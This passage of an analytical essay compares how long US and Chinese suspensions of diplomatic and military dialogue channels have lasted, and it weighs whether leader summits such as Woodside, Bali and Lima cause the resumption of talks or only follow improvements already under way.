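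American cuts have tended to last longer than Chinese ones. Beijing's typical cut lasted seven or eight months, depending on which channel one counts for 2022. One of Washington's six cuts lasted more than four years, and two have no known end. The difference would be larger if the table included lapses, because Trump's first administration let three of its four cabinet dialogues lapse without announcing a suspension. Beijing has a reputation as the government that stops talking partly because it announces its decisions.

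Beijing's cuts may be getting longer. Before 2022, it usually restored its main military talks within nine months. Restoring them took 17 months after Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, and the arms-control consultations Beijing suspended in July 2024 are not known to have resumed.

Washington has also used summits as leverage. Shattuck recalls that Nixon threatened to cancel a meeting with Soviet leaders to make them limit their support for North Vietnam, much as Beijing used Xi's planned visit to Washington in September 2026. Llewellyn Thompson, a former American ambassador to Moscow, disagreed with this approach and compared each negotiation to a separate spin of a roulette wheel, with no necessary connection to the last.

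Shattuck wants Beijing to separate AI and nuclear risk from Taiwan. His model is Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader who in the late 1980s separated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles from a larger arms-control package. But Gorbachev did this because he wanted the treaty, and Beijing would have the same reason only if it valued AI talks for their own sake.

### How summits reopen channels

Chinese military officials are reluctant to start talks with Americans without authorisation from political leaders, according to Zhao. The defence minister cannot always give that authorisation. In 2024 the minister, Dong Jun, did not sit on the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, and the Jamestown Foundation describes his role as mainly diplomatic.

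American officials have often started with lower-level contacts. Kan cites a 1999 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, which found that the American military began with exchanges between junior officers and hoped to work up to agreement on strategy, while the Chinese military wanted agreement at the top before specific activities. American admirals who asked Chinese generals to resume talks were therefore often asking people who lacked the authority to decide.

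The events of 2023 fit this account. Inquirer's *The China-US military chill* (2023) reported that neither Blinken nor Austin could restart military talks that June. The talks resumed after Xi agreed to them at Woodside, without a treaty or a change in the law. Robertson adds that China also stopped its aggressive interceptions of American forces after the summit.

Summits also create pressure for results, because officials spend months preparing them and both leaders want something to announce at the end. Restoring a suspended channel is an easy choice, since the staff already know the subject and neither leader has to change position on Taiwan. It especially suits the government that made the cut. Beijing could present the military talks agreed at Woodside as a contribution to better relations, although it was only restoring what it had cancelled 15 months earlier.

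This strengthens the bad incentive that American critics complained about after the cuts of 2010. Resuming military dialogue was a top priority for the Biden administration during much of 2023, according to China-US Focus, so Beijing could hope to be rewarded for agreeing to it.

Both governments also try to avoid new shocks while they prepare a summit. In 2023 the State Department held back sanctions, and in September 2026 Trump kept the $14 billion Taiwan arms package on hold. Taiwan's defence minister said then that Washington had not told him of any policy change and that talks on individual deals were continuing (Wu 2026, *A $14 billion U.S. arms deal to Taiwan is stalled*). Officials were mainly delaying announcements, so the arms sales could cause the same quarrel later.

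The protection can end soon after the leaders go home, as it did when Dong refused to meet Austin days after the Lima summit.

### Did the summits cause the repair?

Perhaps the leaders meet only when both governments already want better relations, in which case the summit is a result of the improvement rather than its cause. Good evidence supports this. In 1995 American and Chinese diplomats had settled much of the dispute over Lee's visa by the end of August, two months before Clinton and Jiang met. By the time of the Woodside summit, the two governments had been repairing relations for six months, starting in Vienna, and Li's dismissal had ended the quarrel over the sanctions on him. Military talks might have resumed that winter without a summit.

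The dates of the meetings provide a partial test of whether summits improve relations or happen because governments already want to improve them. Biden and Xi met in Bali in 2022, and Trump and Xi met in Buenos Aires in 2018, both during G20 summits whose dates they did not choose. Relations improved as each date approached. But a leader can still refuse a private meeting at a G20, so even a fixed date does not make the meeting independent of what the governments want.

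Summits also look more powerful than they are because they are frequent. Leaders of the Pacific economies have met almost every year since 1993, and G20 leaders have met at least once a year since 2008. The American and Chinese leaders therefore usually have a chance to meet within a few months of any date, so many channels would have reopened close to a summit by coincidence. The maritime talks of February 2008 and the defence talks of February 2009 resumed after meetings of lower-ranking officials.

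Some summits left channels shut, which is stronger evidence that a summit alone is not enough to reopen them. George W. Bush met Jiang in Shanghai in October 2001 and in Beijing the following February, but Rumsfeld kept his restrictions on military exchanges. Hu came to Washington in April 2010, but China's army still refused to receive Gates that June. In Bali, Biden and Xi restored climate talks but left seven of the eight measures in place.

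American and Chinese leaders have met in Lima, Busan, Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen since China suspended the arms-control consultations, but none of these five meetings is known to have revived them. Summits seem to help restore a channel faster when both governments already want it, because they give officials permission and a deadline, but they have done much less for a channel that one government was content to lose.
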